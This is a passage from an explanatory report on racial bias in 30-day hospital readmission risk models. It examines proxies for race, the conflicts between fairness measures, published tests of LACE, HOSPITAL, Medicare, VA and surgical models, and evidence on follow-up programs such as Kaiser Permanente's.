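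Adding Black patients would not solve this by itself. With 500 patients in each group, the model would predict 17% for everyone, which is 3 points too high for one group and 3 points too low for the other. To predict accurately for both groups, it needs an input that separates routine visits from urgent ones, such as whether the patient has a regular doctor.

Small samples also make it hard to detect a difference between groups. If 14 of 100 Black patients are readmitted, the true rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 21%. A model fitted to so few patients may learn patterns that arose by chance.

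The severity of the shortage depends on the data source. Black patients accounted for about 15% of Adisa's training admissions, or roughly 43,000, which should be enough. National Medicare records contain even more. A shortage is more likely when one hospital trains a model on its own colectomies. Black patients may also be under-represented in models built only on traditional Medicare, since more of them have Medicare Advantage. Van Walraven and colleagues built LACE on only 2,393 people, and race is not among the published inputs they considered.

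### Hospital and ZIP code as stand-ins for race

Developers can delete the race column, but other columns may contain much of the same information. In the invented city with two hospitals, three-quarters of Black patients had surgery at North and three-quarters of White patients at South. Someone who guessed patients' race from their hospital would be right three times out of four.

A model trained on the city's records with the hospital as its only input gives every patient at the same hospital the same risk. At North, 62 of 400 patients return, so everyone there gets a risk of 15.5%. At South, 42 of 400 return, so everyone there gets 10.5%.

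| | Black patients | White patients | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual readmission rate | 15.0% | 11.0% | 4.0 |
| Average score without a race column | 14.25% | 11.75% | 2.5 |
| Share above a threshold of 12% | 75% | 25% | 50 |

The model does not use patients' race, but its scores still reproduce 2.5 points of the 4-point gap, and applying the threshold to those scores produces a 50-point difference in the share of patients who get help. The scores are also wrong for some individuals. Black patients at South have a true risk of 12% but a score of 10.5%, so none of them gets a call, while all white patients at North, whose true risk is 14%, get one.

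A ZIP code, or any combination of inputs that differs by race, can work in the same way. In an essay that Stoyanovich and Wood also reprint, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus object to the idea of making a model fair by removing sensitive columns. They argue that most data are biased, so developers must either remove everything or keep biased inputs.

Whether to keep a stand-in depends on why it predicts readmission. If North has a higher rate because its patients get worse wound care, knowing the hospital helps the model estimate their actual risk. If North just admits people more readily, knowing the hospital helps the model predict who will be readmitted, but not who needs to be.

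Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that an input of the second kind can make a model worse. Their main example is arrests, but the same reasoning applies to hospital stays. Suppose two patients each had two hospital stays last year, one near a hospital that admits patients readily and the other near a hospital that admits only the very ill. The second patient was probably sicker, because patients must be more ill to be admitted there. A model trained on readmissions may still score the first patient higher, because her hospital is more likely to admit her again.

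Their rule is to leave out an input if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it correlates with the recorded outcome in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. They tested it on a synthetic version of the data from the 2019 cost study, using two models that predicted cost. One had 150 inputs, including past costs, age, sex and race, and the other had only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and it selected more Black patients, however many places the program had. The rule is harder to apply to readmission because hospitals rarely have a separate measure of need to check against.

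### A checklist for readmission models

Wang and colleagues designed their checklist so that hospitals could look for such problems before using a model. It covers six sources of bias.

| Source of bias | What the hospital should ask |
|---|---|
| Label | Is the outcome a good measure of patients' health or needs? |
| Modeling | Do the inputs or the design put one group at a disadvantage, and does the model leave out anything important? |
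| Population | Do the training patients resemble the patients the hospital will score? |
| Measurement | Do the inputs and the outcome mean the same thing in every group, and does one group have more missing data? |
| Missing validation | Has anyone checked how well the model works in each group? |
| Human use | Could staff respond differently to the same score, or could even an accurate model widen differences in care? |

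The researchers tried it on four logistic regression models: LACE, HOSPITAL, HATRIX and the readmission model in Johns Hopkins ACG, a commercial system. They assumed a hospital would use the models to choose patients for follow-up after discharge, and their main concern was unfair treatment of Black patients and poor patients. LACE and HOSPITAL raised the most concerns and HATRIX the fewest, while ACG had the most questions they couldn't answer. They found no study that had compared any of the four models' performance across racial groups.

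These ratings are judgments about published descriptions of the models. One researcher assessed each model and at least two others checked the result, but nobody ran the models on patients. HATRIX's good rating therefore doesn't show that it makes fewer errors for Black patients than LACE does, and Wang and colleagues say that no model is inherently better than the others.

One of their criticisms of LACE and HOSPITAL is that the scores use too few inputs, four and seven respectively. They cite a study of heart attack patients in which the racial difference in readmission disappeared after adjustment for a comprehensive set of patient factors. A model without those factors could miss real differences in risk. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' smaller model did better than their larger one, but it left out past spending and demographics and kept the detailed measures of health. By that reasoning,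 LACE measures illness too crudely and gives too much weight to past use of care, with up to 4 points for visits to the emergency department.

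## What tests of readmission models by race have found

Researchers can test a readmission model by running it on past hospital stays and comparing the patients it rated high-risk with those who returned, separately for Black and White patients. Wang and colleagues found no such test of LACE or HOSPITAL for their 2022 checklist, but researchers have since tested both scores and several newer models. The largest test covers adults of all ages with every kind of insurance, and a few cover only surgical patients. No test appears to cover surgical patients in Medicare specifically, the group in which the national studies measured the readmission gap.

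### The measures and why they conflict

Suppose a model scores 1,000 Black and 1,000 White surgical patients and flags everyone whose score is above a threshold. At the national rates for major surgery, 14.8% of the Black patients and 12.8% of the White patients are readmitted.

| Per 1,000 patients | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, returned | 90 | 78 |
| Flagged, did not return | 232 | 201 |
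| Not flagged, returned | 58 | 50 |
| Not flagged, did not return | 620 | 671 |
| False negative rate | 58 of 148 (39%) | 50 of 128 (39%) |
| Positive predictive value | 90 of 322 (28%) | 78 of 279 (28%) |
| False positive rate | 232 of 852 (27%) | 201 of 872 (23%) |

The false negative rate is the share of readmitted patients whom the model did not flag. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who are readmitted, in this case 28%. The false positive rate is the share of patients not readmitted whom the model flagged.

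These counts are not enough to calculate calibration or AUC, which depend on the patients' risk scores. A model is well calibrated for Black patients if about 15 of every 100 it gives a 15% risk are readmitted, and the same match holds at other risk levels. AUC measures only how well the scores rank patients who are readmitted above those who aren't.

A model can predict a group's average risk accurately but still rank patients within that group poorly. Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022), in *Peeking into a black box*, tested a model that predicts death in intensive care, not readmission. After they retrained it on a second hospital system's records, its average predicted risk was closer to the actual death rate for Black patients than for any other ethnic group, but it was worse at distinguishing who would die among Black patients than in any other group. Those records included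 only 354 intensive-care stays by Black patients, with about 33 deaths, so the ranking result is uncertain.

In the table, the false negative rate and PPV are the same for both groups but the false positive rate is not. This follows from the different readmission rates. Call a group's readmission rate p. Out of all its patients, the model correctly flags a share of p × (1 − FNR), where FNR is the false negative rate. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, which is 72/28, or about 2.6, when PPV is 28%. Multiplying the two gives the wrongly flagged patients as a share of the whole group. Dividing by the share who did not return, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate (FPR):

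FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is 0.174 × 2.57 × 0.61, or 27%, for Black patients and 0.147 × 2.57 × 0.61, or 23%, for White patients. If PPV and the false negative rate are equal, the group with the higher readmission rate must have the higher false positive rate. Developers could instead equalise the false positive rate at 25%, but with the same false negative rate for both groups, PPV would then be 30% for Black patients and 26% for White patients. All three measures can be equal only if the two groups have the same readmission rate or the model produces no false positives.

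### How accurate scores produce unequal errors

Even a perfectly calibrated score can have very different error rates in two groups. Suppose a model gives every patient a risk of either 10% or 25%, and both figures are exactly right for Black and White patients. For overall readmission rates to be 14.8% among Black patients and 12.8% among White patients, 32% of Black patients and about 19% of White patients must be in the higher category. If the hospital flags everyone in that category for a call, the share of patients called differs by 13 percentage points between the groups, while their readmission rates differ by 2 points.

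In this example, the model's risk estimates are correct for every patient, and a flagged patient has a 25% chance of returning in either group. The error rates still differ by race. The false negative rate is 46% for Black patients and 64% for White patients, and the false positive rate is 28% for Black patients and 16% for White patients. Seen alone, these rates could wrongly suggest that the model underserves White patients and wastes calls on Black patients.

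The measure to prioritize depends on how the hospital uses the score. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, argue for prioritizing the false negative rate for readmission, because a missed patient can come to more harm than one who gets an unnecessary call. This is reasonable when a hospital can help everyone it flags. But if its nurses have time for only 50 calls a week, an unnecessary call can take the place of one to a patient who needs it, so PPV matters more.

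### 10.6 million discharges in Maryland and Florida

The largest test is *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (Wang, Weiner and colleagues, 2024). It used nearly all adult hospital stays from 2016 to 2019 in Maryland (about 1.9 million) and Florida (about 8.7 million), and counted unplanned readmissions using CMS's rules. It included surgical patients but did not report their results separately. Medicare covered 42% of Black patients' stays and 53% of White patients' stays in Maryland, and 41% and 60% in Florida. Black patients were much younger than White patients, with an average age of 54 compared with 61 in Maryland, and 51 compared with 63 in Florida.

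The researchers applied LACE with its usual threshold of 10 points. The billing records contained no blood results, so the researchers dropped hemoglobin and sodium from HOSPITAL and lowered its threshold for high risk to 5 points. The last column below is calculated from the rounded flagged shares and error rates in the published results, so it may be off by about a point.

| Score, state and group | Readmission rate | Share flagged | False negative rate | False positive rate | PPV |
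|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACE, Maryland, Black | 12.8% | 18.6% | 63% | 16% | 25% |
| LACE, Maryland, White | 11.1% | 12.9% | 72% | 11% | 24% |
| LACE, Florida, Black | 17.1% | 21.3% | 60% | 18% | 32% |
| LACE, Florida, White | 13.9% | 14.8% | 71% | 12% | 27% |
| HOSPITAL, Maryland, Black | 12.8% | 14.1% | 69% | 12% | 28% |
| HOSPITAL, Maryland, White | 11.1% | 11.6% | 75% | 10% | 24% |
| HOSPITAL, Florida, Black | 17.1% | 18.3% | 59% | 14% | 38% |
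| HOSPITAL, Florida, White | 13.9% | 14.1% | 71% | 12% | 29% |

Both scores missed most of the patients who returned, whatever their race. They missed a larger share of White patients and wrongly flagged a larger share of Black patients. The same pattern appeared by income. In Maryland, LACE missed 65% of returning patients from the poorest quarter of ZIP codes and 71% of the others. Wang and colleagues list the racial difference in LACE's false negative rate in Maryland as not statistically significant, which is hard to believe with about 195,000 readmissions in the comparison.

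The share of patients LACE flags depends on the cutoff score, so it is not their average predicted risk. Flagging everyone with 5 points or more would have made the share far higher without changing any patient's score. The paper treats this share as LACE's predicted readmission rate. By that measure, LACE overestimated readmissions in both groups, and by more for Black patients (18.6% predicted and 12.8% observed in Maryland). The 5.7-percentage-point racial difference in the share flagged matters to patients because flagging decides who gets help, but it is not evidence that LACE exaggerates Black patients' risk.

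LACE's positive predictive values in Florida suggest that, if anything, it understated Black patients' risk. Among patients it flagged, 32% of Black patients returned, compared with 27% of White patients. Among those it did not flag, 13% of Black patients and 12% of White patients returned. If LACE had overstated Black patients' risk, they should have returned less often than White patients in the same category.

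### Medicare's own model

Wang and colleagues also tested the model that CMS uses to compare hospitals' readmission rates, whose inputs are age and more than 100 other variables, mostly diagnoses. They used only the version for medical patients, so the results don't apply directly to surgery. They ran it once with the published weights and once with new weights fitted to half of each state's medical patients.

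| Version and state | False negative rate, Black and White | False positive rate, Black and White | AUC, Black and White |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published, Maryland | 24% and 34% | 54% and 43% | 0.67 and 0.65 |
| As published, Florida | 28% and 47% | 47% and 34% | 0.68 and 0.63 |
| Retrained, Maryland | 26% and 31% | 35% and 31% | 0.74 and 0.74 |
| Retrained, Florida | 28% and 41% | 38% and 30% | 0.72 and 0.68 |

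These false negative rates are much lower than those of LACE and HOSPITAL, mainly because the researchers chose a threshold that flags far more people. In Maryland, the published version flagged about half of all medical patients, and the retrained version flagged more than a third. A hospital could also lower LACE's false negative rate by flagging half of its patients.

AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it gives a fairer comparison. Retraining raised it in both states, and every version had an AUC at least as high for Black patients as for White patients. The same was true of LACE and HOSPITAL, with the largest difference in Florida, where HOSPITAL had an AUC of 0.69 for Black patients and 0.65 for White patients. This is evidence against the worry that a model fitted mostly to White patients will be bad at distinguishing high-risk from low-risk Black patients.

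The published version also shows that the share of patients flagged may have little to do with average risk. In Maryland, its average predicted risk was 10.8% for Black patients and 10.3% for White patients, but judging by its error rates, it flagged roughly 57% of Black patients and 46% of White patients. The threshold must have fallen where many patients' scores were close together, so a slight difference in risk moved many people across it.

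After retraining, the model's average predicted risk in Maryland was 15.8% for Black patients and 14.1% for White patients. The paper compares these figures with the readmission rates of all Black and White patients, 12.8% and 11.1%, and concludes that the model overestimated risk. But the model scored only medical patients, who are probably readmitted more often than the average patient. A model fitted to a random half of these patients should predict close to the average rate in the other half, so the apparent overestimate probably comes from comparing different groups of patients. Checking the model's calibration by race would require the actual readmission rates of Black and White medical patients.

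### What the accuracy scores leave out

Wang and colleagues concluded from Brier scores that the HOSPITAL model had the best calibration, and that all the models were better calibrated for White patients than for Black patients. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, which is 1 for a readmission and 0 otherwise, so lower scores are better. For a patient with a predicted risk of 20%, the squared difference is 0.64 if the patient is readmitted and 0.04 if not.

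However, the paper's Brier scores equal the error rates for every model, state and racial group. For LACE in Maryland, for example, both are 0.18 for White patients and 0.22 for Black patients. This would happen if the calculation used the final yes-or-no prediction instead of the predicted risk, because the squared difference between prediction and outcome would then be 1 for each mistake and 0 for each correct prediction. The Brier scores therefore provide no information about calibration beyond what the error rates provide.

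The share of patients a model misclassifies is also a poor guide to which model is better. In Maryland, HOSPITAL misclassified 17% of patients, LACE 19%, and the retrained Medicare model 32%. A model that flagged nobody would have misclassified only the 11.3% who were readmitted, a lower error rate than any of the three. HOSPITAL did well on this measure mainly because it flagged few people.

The paper's one other check, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, compares predicted and observed readmissions across levels of risk. The paper calls the fit "excellent", but the reported P values are all below 0.001, which means that the predictions did not match the outcomes. With millions of stays, even a trivial mismatch would produce such values, so the test doesn't show that the models were seriously miscalibrated. It is still unknown whether these models are equally well calibrated for Black and White patients.

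The data also omit some readmissions, because many Maryland patients use hospitals in neighbouring states and the records do not track patients across state lines. A flagged patient who was readmitted in Washington or Delaware would count as a false positive.

### Why the scores missed more White patients

Wang and colleagues were surprised to find a higher false negative rate among White patients, who were less ill and returned less often. They suggest that it reflects how people use hospitals. White patients may come back for low-risk problems that no model would predict. Black patients may delay or go without care, so a model correctly rates them as high-risk but the records show no readmission. If so, Black patients' higher false positive rate would be a sign of unmet need, and it would be a mistake to cut their follow-up calls because of it.

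That could be true, but the results can be explained without it. In Maryland, LACE flagged 18.6% of Black patients and 12.9% of White patients. Among White patients, 24.1% of those flagged returned to the hospital, as did 9.2% of those not flagged. If Black patients had returned at the same two rates, their false negative rate would have been 62.5%, and the actual rate was 63%. The same calculation for Florida gives 61%, and the actual rate was 60%. The difference in LACE's false negative rates therefore comes almost entirely from the larger share of Black patients above the threshold. For HOSPITAL, the difference in the share flagged explains more than half of the difference in false negative rates in each state.

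LACE flags more Black patients because its inputs differ by race. In Maryland, Black patients had longer stays (5.2 days compared with 4.7) and more chronic illness, both of which raise the LACE score.

Flagged Black patients returned to the hospital slightly more often than flagged White patients in Maryland and clearly more often in Florida. If many of them had needed a bed but never got one, they should have returned less often. The false positive rate is therefore not good evidence that Black patients go without hospital care. These results don't rule that out, because Black patients may have been sicker than White patients with the same score, and their recorded returns could be higher even if some needed returns never happened.

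The same calculation roughly shows how much of the readmission gap the LACE flag reflects. If Black patients had returned at the same rates as White patients in the same LACE category, 12.0% would have returned in Maryland instead of 12.8%, and 15.0% in Florida instead of 17.1%. The difference in flagging corresponds to about half of the 1.6-point gap in Maryland and about a third of the 3.2-point gap in Florida. The rest is a difference between Black and White patients in the same category. A hospital that relied on the flag alone would call a larger share of its Black patients than of its White patients, but would still miss part of the Black patients' extra risk.

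### Differences between hospitals

The gaps in error rates varied a lot from hospital to hospital, especially in Florida. Some of this variation is bound to be chance, because a hospital with few Black patients may have only a handful of readmissions among them.

Wang and colleagues grouped hospitals by their share of Black patients and found that the racial differences in error rates shrank towards zero as that share rose. In Maryland, the differences were particularly small at hospitals where more than half of patients were Black. At such hospitals in Florida, the differences for LACE and HOSPITAL reversed direction. The differences for the two versions of Medicare's model widened again at Florida hospitals where more than 60% of patients were Black, but there were few of these hospitals.

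The base-rate formula offers a simple explanation for the Maryland result. At hospitals where more than 70% of patients were Black, Black and White patients were readmitted at about the same rate, so the formula doesn't require the error rates to differ. But both groups were readmitted more often than average, and the hospitals were in poor neighbourhoods. The researchers warn against reading equal errors there as a sign of good care.

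A second paper, *Assessing racial bias in healthcare predictive models* (Wang, Weiner and colleagues, 2024), found the same pattern of errors in 2.4 million Maryland discharges from the same years. This is hardly independent confirmation, since the two papers must share most of their patients. The second paper also found that changing the threshold traded fairness against overall performance, and the researchers judged the usual thresholds to be reasonable compromises.

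Some trade-off between false negatives and false positives is unavoidable. A model with a threshold of zero flags every patient, so the false negative rate is 0% and the false positive rate is 100% in both groups. If the threshold is so high that no patient reaches it, the rates are reversed. Both settings give the two groups equal error rates, but neither is useful. The gap in error rates between groups therefore depends on the threshold as well as the model, and a hospital that uses a different threshold from the one in a published test can't assume it will see the same gap.

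### Nearly equal error rates in Boston

Adisa's model, from a Boston hospital, performed almost equally well for Black and White patients. In a test on 62,285 later admissions of all kinds, it missed 38.7% of the Black patients who were readmitted and 38.6% of the White patients. Of the patients it flagged, 28.6% of Black patients and 28.5% of White patients were readmitted. AUC was 0.694 for Black patients and 0.689 for White patients. If about 18% of each group were readmitted, as in the whole sample, the test included some 2,000 readmissions of Black patients, enough to rule out a difference of more than about 2.5 percentage points in the share of readmissions missed.

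The study does not give false positive rates by race, although by the formula a difference would show up there. If 18% of both groups were readmitted, the false positive rate would be about 34% for each. If 20% of Black patients and 18% of White patients were readmitted, the rates would be 38% and 34%, with every published figure unchanged. The near-equality may still mean that Black and White patients were readmitted about equally often at this hospital, in which case the model had no gap to reproduce.

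The model's errors were equal across racial groups, but it did not predict readmission well. Its Brier score was 0.146, little more than 1% better than the 0.148 (0.1806 × 0.8194) that would come from giving every patient the average risk of 18.06%. Adisa's two other models scored 0.217 and 0.224, worse than giving everyone the average. Training had given extra weight to the patients who were readmitted, which tends to push predicted risks too high.

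Adisa also set a lenient standard for fairness, counting a model as equitable if false negative rates differed by no more than 10 percentage points. LACE, with a gap of about 9 points in Maryland, would meet that standard.

An earlier model for psychiatric patients had its highest error rate for Black patients, but the differences between racial groups were not statistically significant, according to *Integrating equity, diversity, and inclusion throughout the lifecycle of artificial intelligence*, a 2025 review.

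### Tests on surgical patients

The best test of a surgical readmission model comes from the hospitals of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained a model on operations from 2013 and followed its performance until 2023, across 1.7 million operations in total. The model's inputs were based on a widely used surgical risk calculator, were available before surgery, and did not include race. The model flagged patients whose predicted readmission risk was above 8.8%.

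On the 2013 operations set aside for testing, the model had an AUC of 0.76, missed 31% of the patients who returned, and had a PPV of 18%. None of the differences between Black and White patients was clear:

| Measure | Black minus White (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | −2.0 | −6.1 to 2.4 |
| False positive rate | 0.8 | −0.6 to 2.2 |
| PPV | 0.8 | −1.0 to 2.7 |

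The ratio of observed to predicted readmissions was also nearly the same in both groups. This is direct evidence on calibration, which the Maryland and Florida study lacks. The interval for the difference between the two ratios ran from −0.08 to 0.08, so the model might still have overestimated or underestimated one group's average risk by several percent relative to the other's.

Like those from Maryland and Florida, these estimates suggest fewer missed Black patients and more false alarms. The interval for the false negative rate includes the retrained Medicare model's 5-point difference in Maryland, so the two results are compatible. Davis and colleagues note that some gaps are expected whenever one threshold applies to groups with different outcome rates.

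Over the next ten years the model became less accurate overall, but the racial differences in its performance stayed roughly the same, except for a wider difference in calibration in 2023. Black veterans returned to the hospital more often than White veterans, particularly between 2016 and 2020.

These results may not hold in Medicare. About 91% of the operations were on men and 60% were outpatient, and the study counted the 30 days from the operation instead of from discharge. Veterans also get care from a single national system, which may reduce differences in access that exist elsewhere.

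The other tests used a national surgical registry that includes patients of all ages. In *Bias in Prediction Models to Identify Patients With Colorectal Cancer*, Lucas, Schootman and colleagues (2024) built four models of readmission after bowel cancer surgery from the records of 112,077 patients, 9.2% of them Black. AUC, false positive rates and false negative rates differed significantly between racial groups in every model. Black patients had a higher false positive rate than White patients in some models. The clearest problem was the false negative rate for patients whose race the registry listed as "other", which was higher than the rate for Black patients in three of the four models.

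Lucas and colleagues also compared the share of each group that received a favourable prediction, using a rule from US employment law. A model passes if the ratio of two groups' shares is between about 0.80 and 1.25 (Ahmed, 2026, *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models*). All four models passed for Black and White patients and failed only for the "other" group, which was small and may have included patients whose race was recorded wrongly.

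The result of such a test can depend on which prediction counts as favourable. In Maryland, LACE flagged Black patients 1.44 times as often as White patients, which fails the rule if being flagged counts as favourable because it brings extra help. If a low-risk rating counts as favourable, the ratio is 0.93 and LACE passes. The first reading makes more sense for a follow-up program, but it would also penalise a model for correctly flagging a larger share of one group as needing help.

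*Development and Fairness Assessment of Machine Learning Models for Predicting 30-Day Readmission*, a 2025 conference abstract by Khosla, Ganiyani and colleagues, reports a much larger disparity after lung cancer surgery. The model flagged a disproportionate number of Hispanic patients, and error rates differed between groups by as much as 33 percentage points. The share of patients flagged differed by only 3 points, so the larger gap must be in the share of readmitted patients the model flagged.

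That figure may be largely due to chance. Of the 23,843 patients, 2.9% were Hispanic and 7.5% of all patients were readmitted, so there were probably about 50 Hispanic readmissions. If the researchers kept a fifth of the data for testing, as is common, the test set would include about 10 of them, and three or four patients could account for the whole difference. Black patients made up 6.3% of the sample, so a test set of that size would include perhaps 23 Black readmissions.

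Roy and colleagues point out that an audit may find no disparity because none exists, because it examined the wrong features, or because the group was too small to reveal one, and that the reported result looks the same in each case. They tested their own audit method on synthetic patients, including a readmission task, and found that whether a disparity reached statistical significance depended heavily on how it compared with the smallest one the sample could detect. For false negative rates, the relevant sample size is the number of readmitted patients in the smaller group. To estimate a rate of 39% to within 5 points, a hospital would need about 370 readmitted Black patients. At a readmission rate of 14.8%, that would require about 2,500 operations on Black patients, more than most hospitals are likely to have for any one procedure.

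Other surgical models have no published comparison by race. In *Preoperative prediction model for risk of readmission after total joint replacement surgery*, Digumarthi, Amin and colleagues (2024) describe a model built from 38,581 operations at a health system in the southeastern US, with Medicare covering about 60% of patients. They checked its errors by gender, Medicare and Medicaid, but not by race. A comparison by race would have been useful because the outcome the model predicted included discharge to a nursing or rehabilitation facility, as well as emergency visits and readmissions. In Pennsylvania, older Black patients went to nursing facilities far more often than similar White patients after knee replacement. A model trained on such an outcome could give Black patients higher scores because of where hospitals send them, even if they were no more likely to return to the hospital.

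*Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of machine learning in heart surgery, notes that researchers rarely check calibration within groups. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of machine learning-based prediction models for readmission risk*, also from 2026, combined 15 studies of hip and knee replacement. The average AUC was 0.76, but the range expected in a new setting ran from 0.38, which is worse than guessing, to 0.94. Because overall accuracy is so hard to predict in a new setting, a reassuring comparison by race at one hospital is weak evidence of how a model will perform at another.

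### Models that read doctors' notes

Language models can predict readmission from the text of a discharge note instead of a table of codes. The best-known example is NYUTron, which a New York health system trained on its own records and described in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (2023). In a live test on 29,286 discharges of all kinds, NYUTron flagged 82% of the patients who returned, with a PPV of 21%. Those figures imply that it flagged about 45% of all patients. Its AUC was 0.79, higher than LACE's in Maryland or Florida, but the outcome it predicted included planned readmissions, which can be easy to predict when the note mentions them.

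The researchers found that NYUTron's performance varied with patients' demographics, but left the causes to future work. The clinical notes it uses could help by recording that a patient lives alone or can't get to a pharmacy, which billing codes usually omit, but they could also do harm because they contain doctors' impressions of their patients, which may differ by race.

No published test appears to have compared a language model's readmission errors for Black and White patients, after surgery or otherwise. The closest study, *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model-Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting* (2025), concerns deaths in intensive care. It describes a method that aims to make a general-purpose model's predictions more accurate and fairer by showing it similar past cases that it had misjudged. The paper also points out that a model can have equal error rates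 across groups and still rely on different clinical information for each.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

All of these tests treat the readmission record as the truth. If hospitals are less likely to admit Black patients than other patients who come back with the same problem, a model that correctly flags those Black patients as high-risk will appear to be wrong.

*Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (2026) used emergency department records from the same Boston database as Adisa to predict which patients the hospital would admit. When race was an input, it lowered the model's predicted chance of admission for Black and Hispanic patients and raised it for White patients. The model also missed more of the Black and Hispanic patients whom the hospital admitted. This suggests that Black patients were less likely to be admitted than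 White patients with similar records, although the records may not capture every difference in how ill they were. The study covers emergency patients in general, not people returning after surgery.

In the table of 1,000 Black patients, suppose that 10 of the 232 false positives went to an emergency department needing admission but were sent home. Counting them as readmissions would raise the readmission rate from 14.8% to 15.8%, raise PPV from 28% to 31%, and lower the false negative rate from 39% to 37%. A test based on recorded readmissions would miss all three changes, however many patients it included.

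## What hospitals do with the scores, and what happens when models are retrained

A racial difference in risk scores can help or harm Black patients, depending on what the hospital does with a high score. In the earlier example of 1,000 Black and 1,000 White surgical patients, the model flagged 322 Black patients and 279 White patients. Of these, 232 Black patients and 201 White patients would not have been readmitted. If a nurse phones each flagged patient, these false alarms waste some of the nurse's time, and the patients who lose out are those who are readmitted without having been flagged. If surgeons turn flagged patients down, the 232 Black patients and 201 White patients would lose an operation that would not have led to a readmission.

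Not every score suits both uses. LACE includes length of stay, so staff can calculate it only around discharge, after the operation. The Veterans Affairs model uses only information available before surgery, so a surgeon could consult a score like that when deciding whether to operate.

### Follow-up programs

Medicare's penalties give hospitals a reason to rank patients by risk and spend money on follow-up for those at highest risk, as Wang and colleagues point out. Kaiser Permanente, a health system that also insures its patients, introduced a large program of this kind at its 21 Northern California hospitals between January 2016 and May 2017. At 6 a.m. on the day a patient is due to leave, software calculates her risk of readmission or death within 30 days. If it is 25% or more, a case manager visits her bedside, calls within two days of her return home, makes an appointment with her own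 doctor and then phones every week for a month. Patients at 45% or more get a call every other day in the first week. *Evaluation of an intervention targeted with predictive analytics to prevent readmissions* reports that about one discharge in five qualified (80,424 of 411,507).

The program seems to have worked. *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions* (Marafino, Schuler and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate of about 1,200 fewer readmissions and 300 fewer deaths a year. That is one fewer readmission for every 33 patients enrolled, or a drop of about 3 percentage points in each patient's risk. The estimate comes from comparing patients before and after the program began, not from a randomized trial, and covers adults with all kinds of illness.

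A randomized trial gave a less encouraging result. In *Effects of a Multimodal Transitional Care Intervention in Patients at High Risk*, Donzé, John and colleagues (2023) used a simplified HOSPITAL score to choose 1,386 medical patients at four Swiss hospitals. Nurses taught half of them about their illnesses, checked their medicines, planned a visit to their family doctor, and called them about 3 and 14 days after discharge. Of the patients who got this help, 21.0% died or had an unplanned readmission within 30 days, compared with 19.3% of those who got usual care. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.5 percentage points lower to 5.9 points higher, so a benefit as large as Kaiser's is unlikely. Perhaps the calls added little to the care Swiss patients already had. Nearly half got home visits from a nurse, and both groups saw their family doctors about equally often after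 discharge.

Other studies of medical patients also report mixed results. *Evaluation of a Transitional Care Program After Hospitalization for Heart Failure* (Baecker, Meyers and colleagues, 2020) found no link between early home visits or calls and readmission among 26,128 patients. Clinic visits within seven days were weakly linked to fewer readmissions. *Interventions to Promote Early Discharge and Avoid Inappropriate Hospital (Re)Admission*, a systematic review, concludes that such programs reduce readmissions somewhat overall but not in the short term, the period a 30-day measure covers.

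Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital's *2024 Application Summary for Bernard J. Tyson National Award* (2024) credits machine learning and automated steps in the hospital's health records with eliminating disparities for Black patients with heart failure. The hospital was applying for an award, so it had reason to present its results favorably, and the effect of choosing patients by score is hard to separate from the effects of the other changes.

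There is even less evidence for surgical patients. *Development and Temporal Validation of a Discharge-Based Administrative Data Risk Model* proposes that nurses could use its score to plan follow-up after surgery for cancer of the womb lining, but says that hospitals should first test it in practice. No trial appears to have tested whether using a score to choose which surgical patients receive follow-up reduces readmissions or narrows the racial gap.

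### Risk and benefit

Follow-up programs usually start with the patients at highest risk, who aren't always the ones a phone call would help most. Suppose Mr Hale and Mrs Pryor have both had bowel surgery. Mr Hale has advanced heart failure and failing kidneys, and his risk of readmission is 50%. Weekly calls from a nurse would lower it only to 48%, because advice by phone can do little for his heart. Mrs Pryor's risk is 25%, mainly because she has a new stoma and doesn't know how to look after it. A nurse who talked her through it would lower her risk to 15%.

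Calling 100 patients like Mr Hale would prevent 2 readmissions, and calling 100 like Mrs Pryor would prevent 10. A program that ranks patients by risk will give its one free place to Mr Hale.

Benefit is harder to estimate than risk, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the calls. Marafino's team compared similar patients from before and after Kaiser's program began, using risk scores that the same model had produced for the earlier patients. Their method, a causal forest, combines thousands of decision trees. Each tree is built to split patients into groups in which the program's effect differs, rather than groups with different readmission rates, as an ordinary tree would.

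The estimated benefit was largest for patients with a risk of about 15% to 35% and shrank at higher risks. Much of that range lies below Kaiser's threshold of 25%. Patients below the threshold were so numerous that they accounted for 63% of all readmissions. The researchers then estimated what would have happened in 2018 if Kaiser had chosen patients by expected benefit within each band of risk.

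| Who gets the program | Patients enrolled in a year | Readmissions prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a risk of 25% or more | 39,985 | 1,246 |
| The 10% with most to gain in each risk band | 18,993 | 1,461 |
| The 20% with most to gain in each risk band | 39,648 | 2,478 |
| The 50% with most to gain in each risk band | 102,534 | 4,458 |

With the same number of places, about twice as many readmissions could be prevented. The figure in the paper's abstract, nearly four times as many, comes from the last row, which requires more than twice as many places.

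Even that is uncertain, because Kaiser had never assigned anyone below the 25% threshold to the program. The estimates for those patients depend on the assumption that they would respond like similar patients above it. Marafino, Plimier and colleagues (2025) later tested whether the program helps low-risk patients by randomly assigning 9,959 of them at 19 Kaiser hospitals to the program or to usual care. The readmission rate was 7.7% in the program and 8.2% with usual care, a difference that could be due to chance. If the difference is real, the program prevents one readmission for every 200 patients enrolled. If the two groups were about the same size, the result is compatible with a reduction of up to 1.6 points, so the program could still have a useful benefit, but the trial doesn't demonstrate one.

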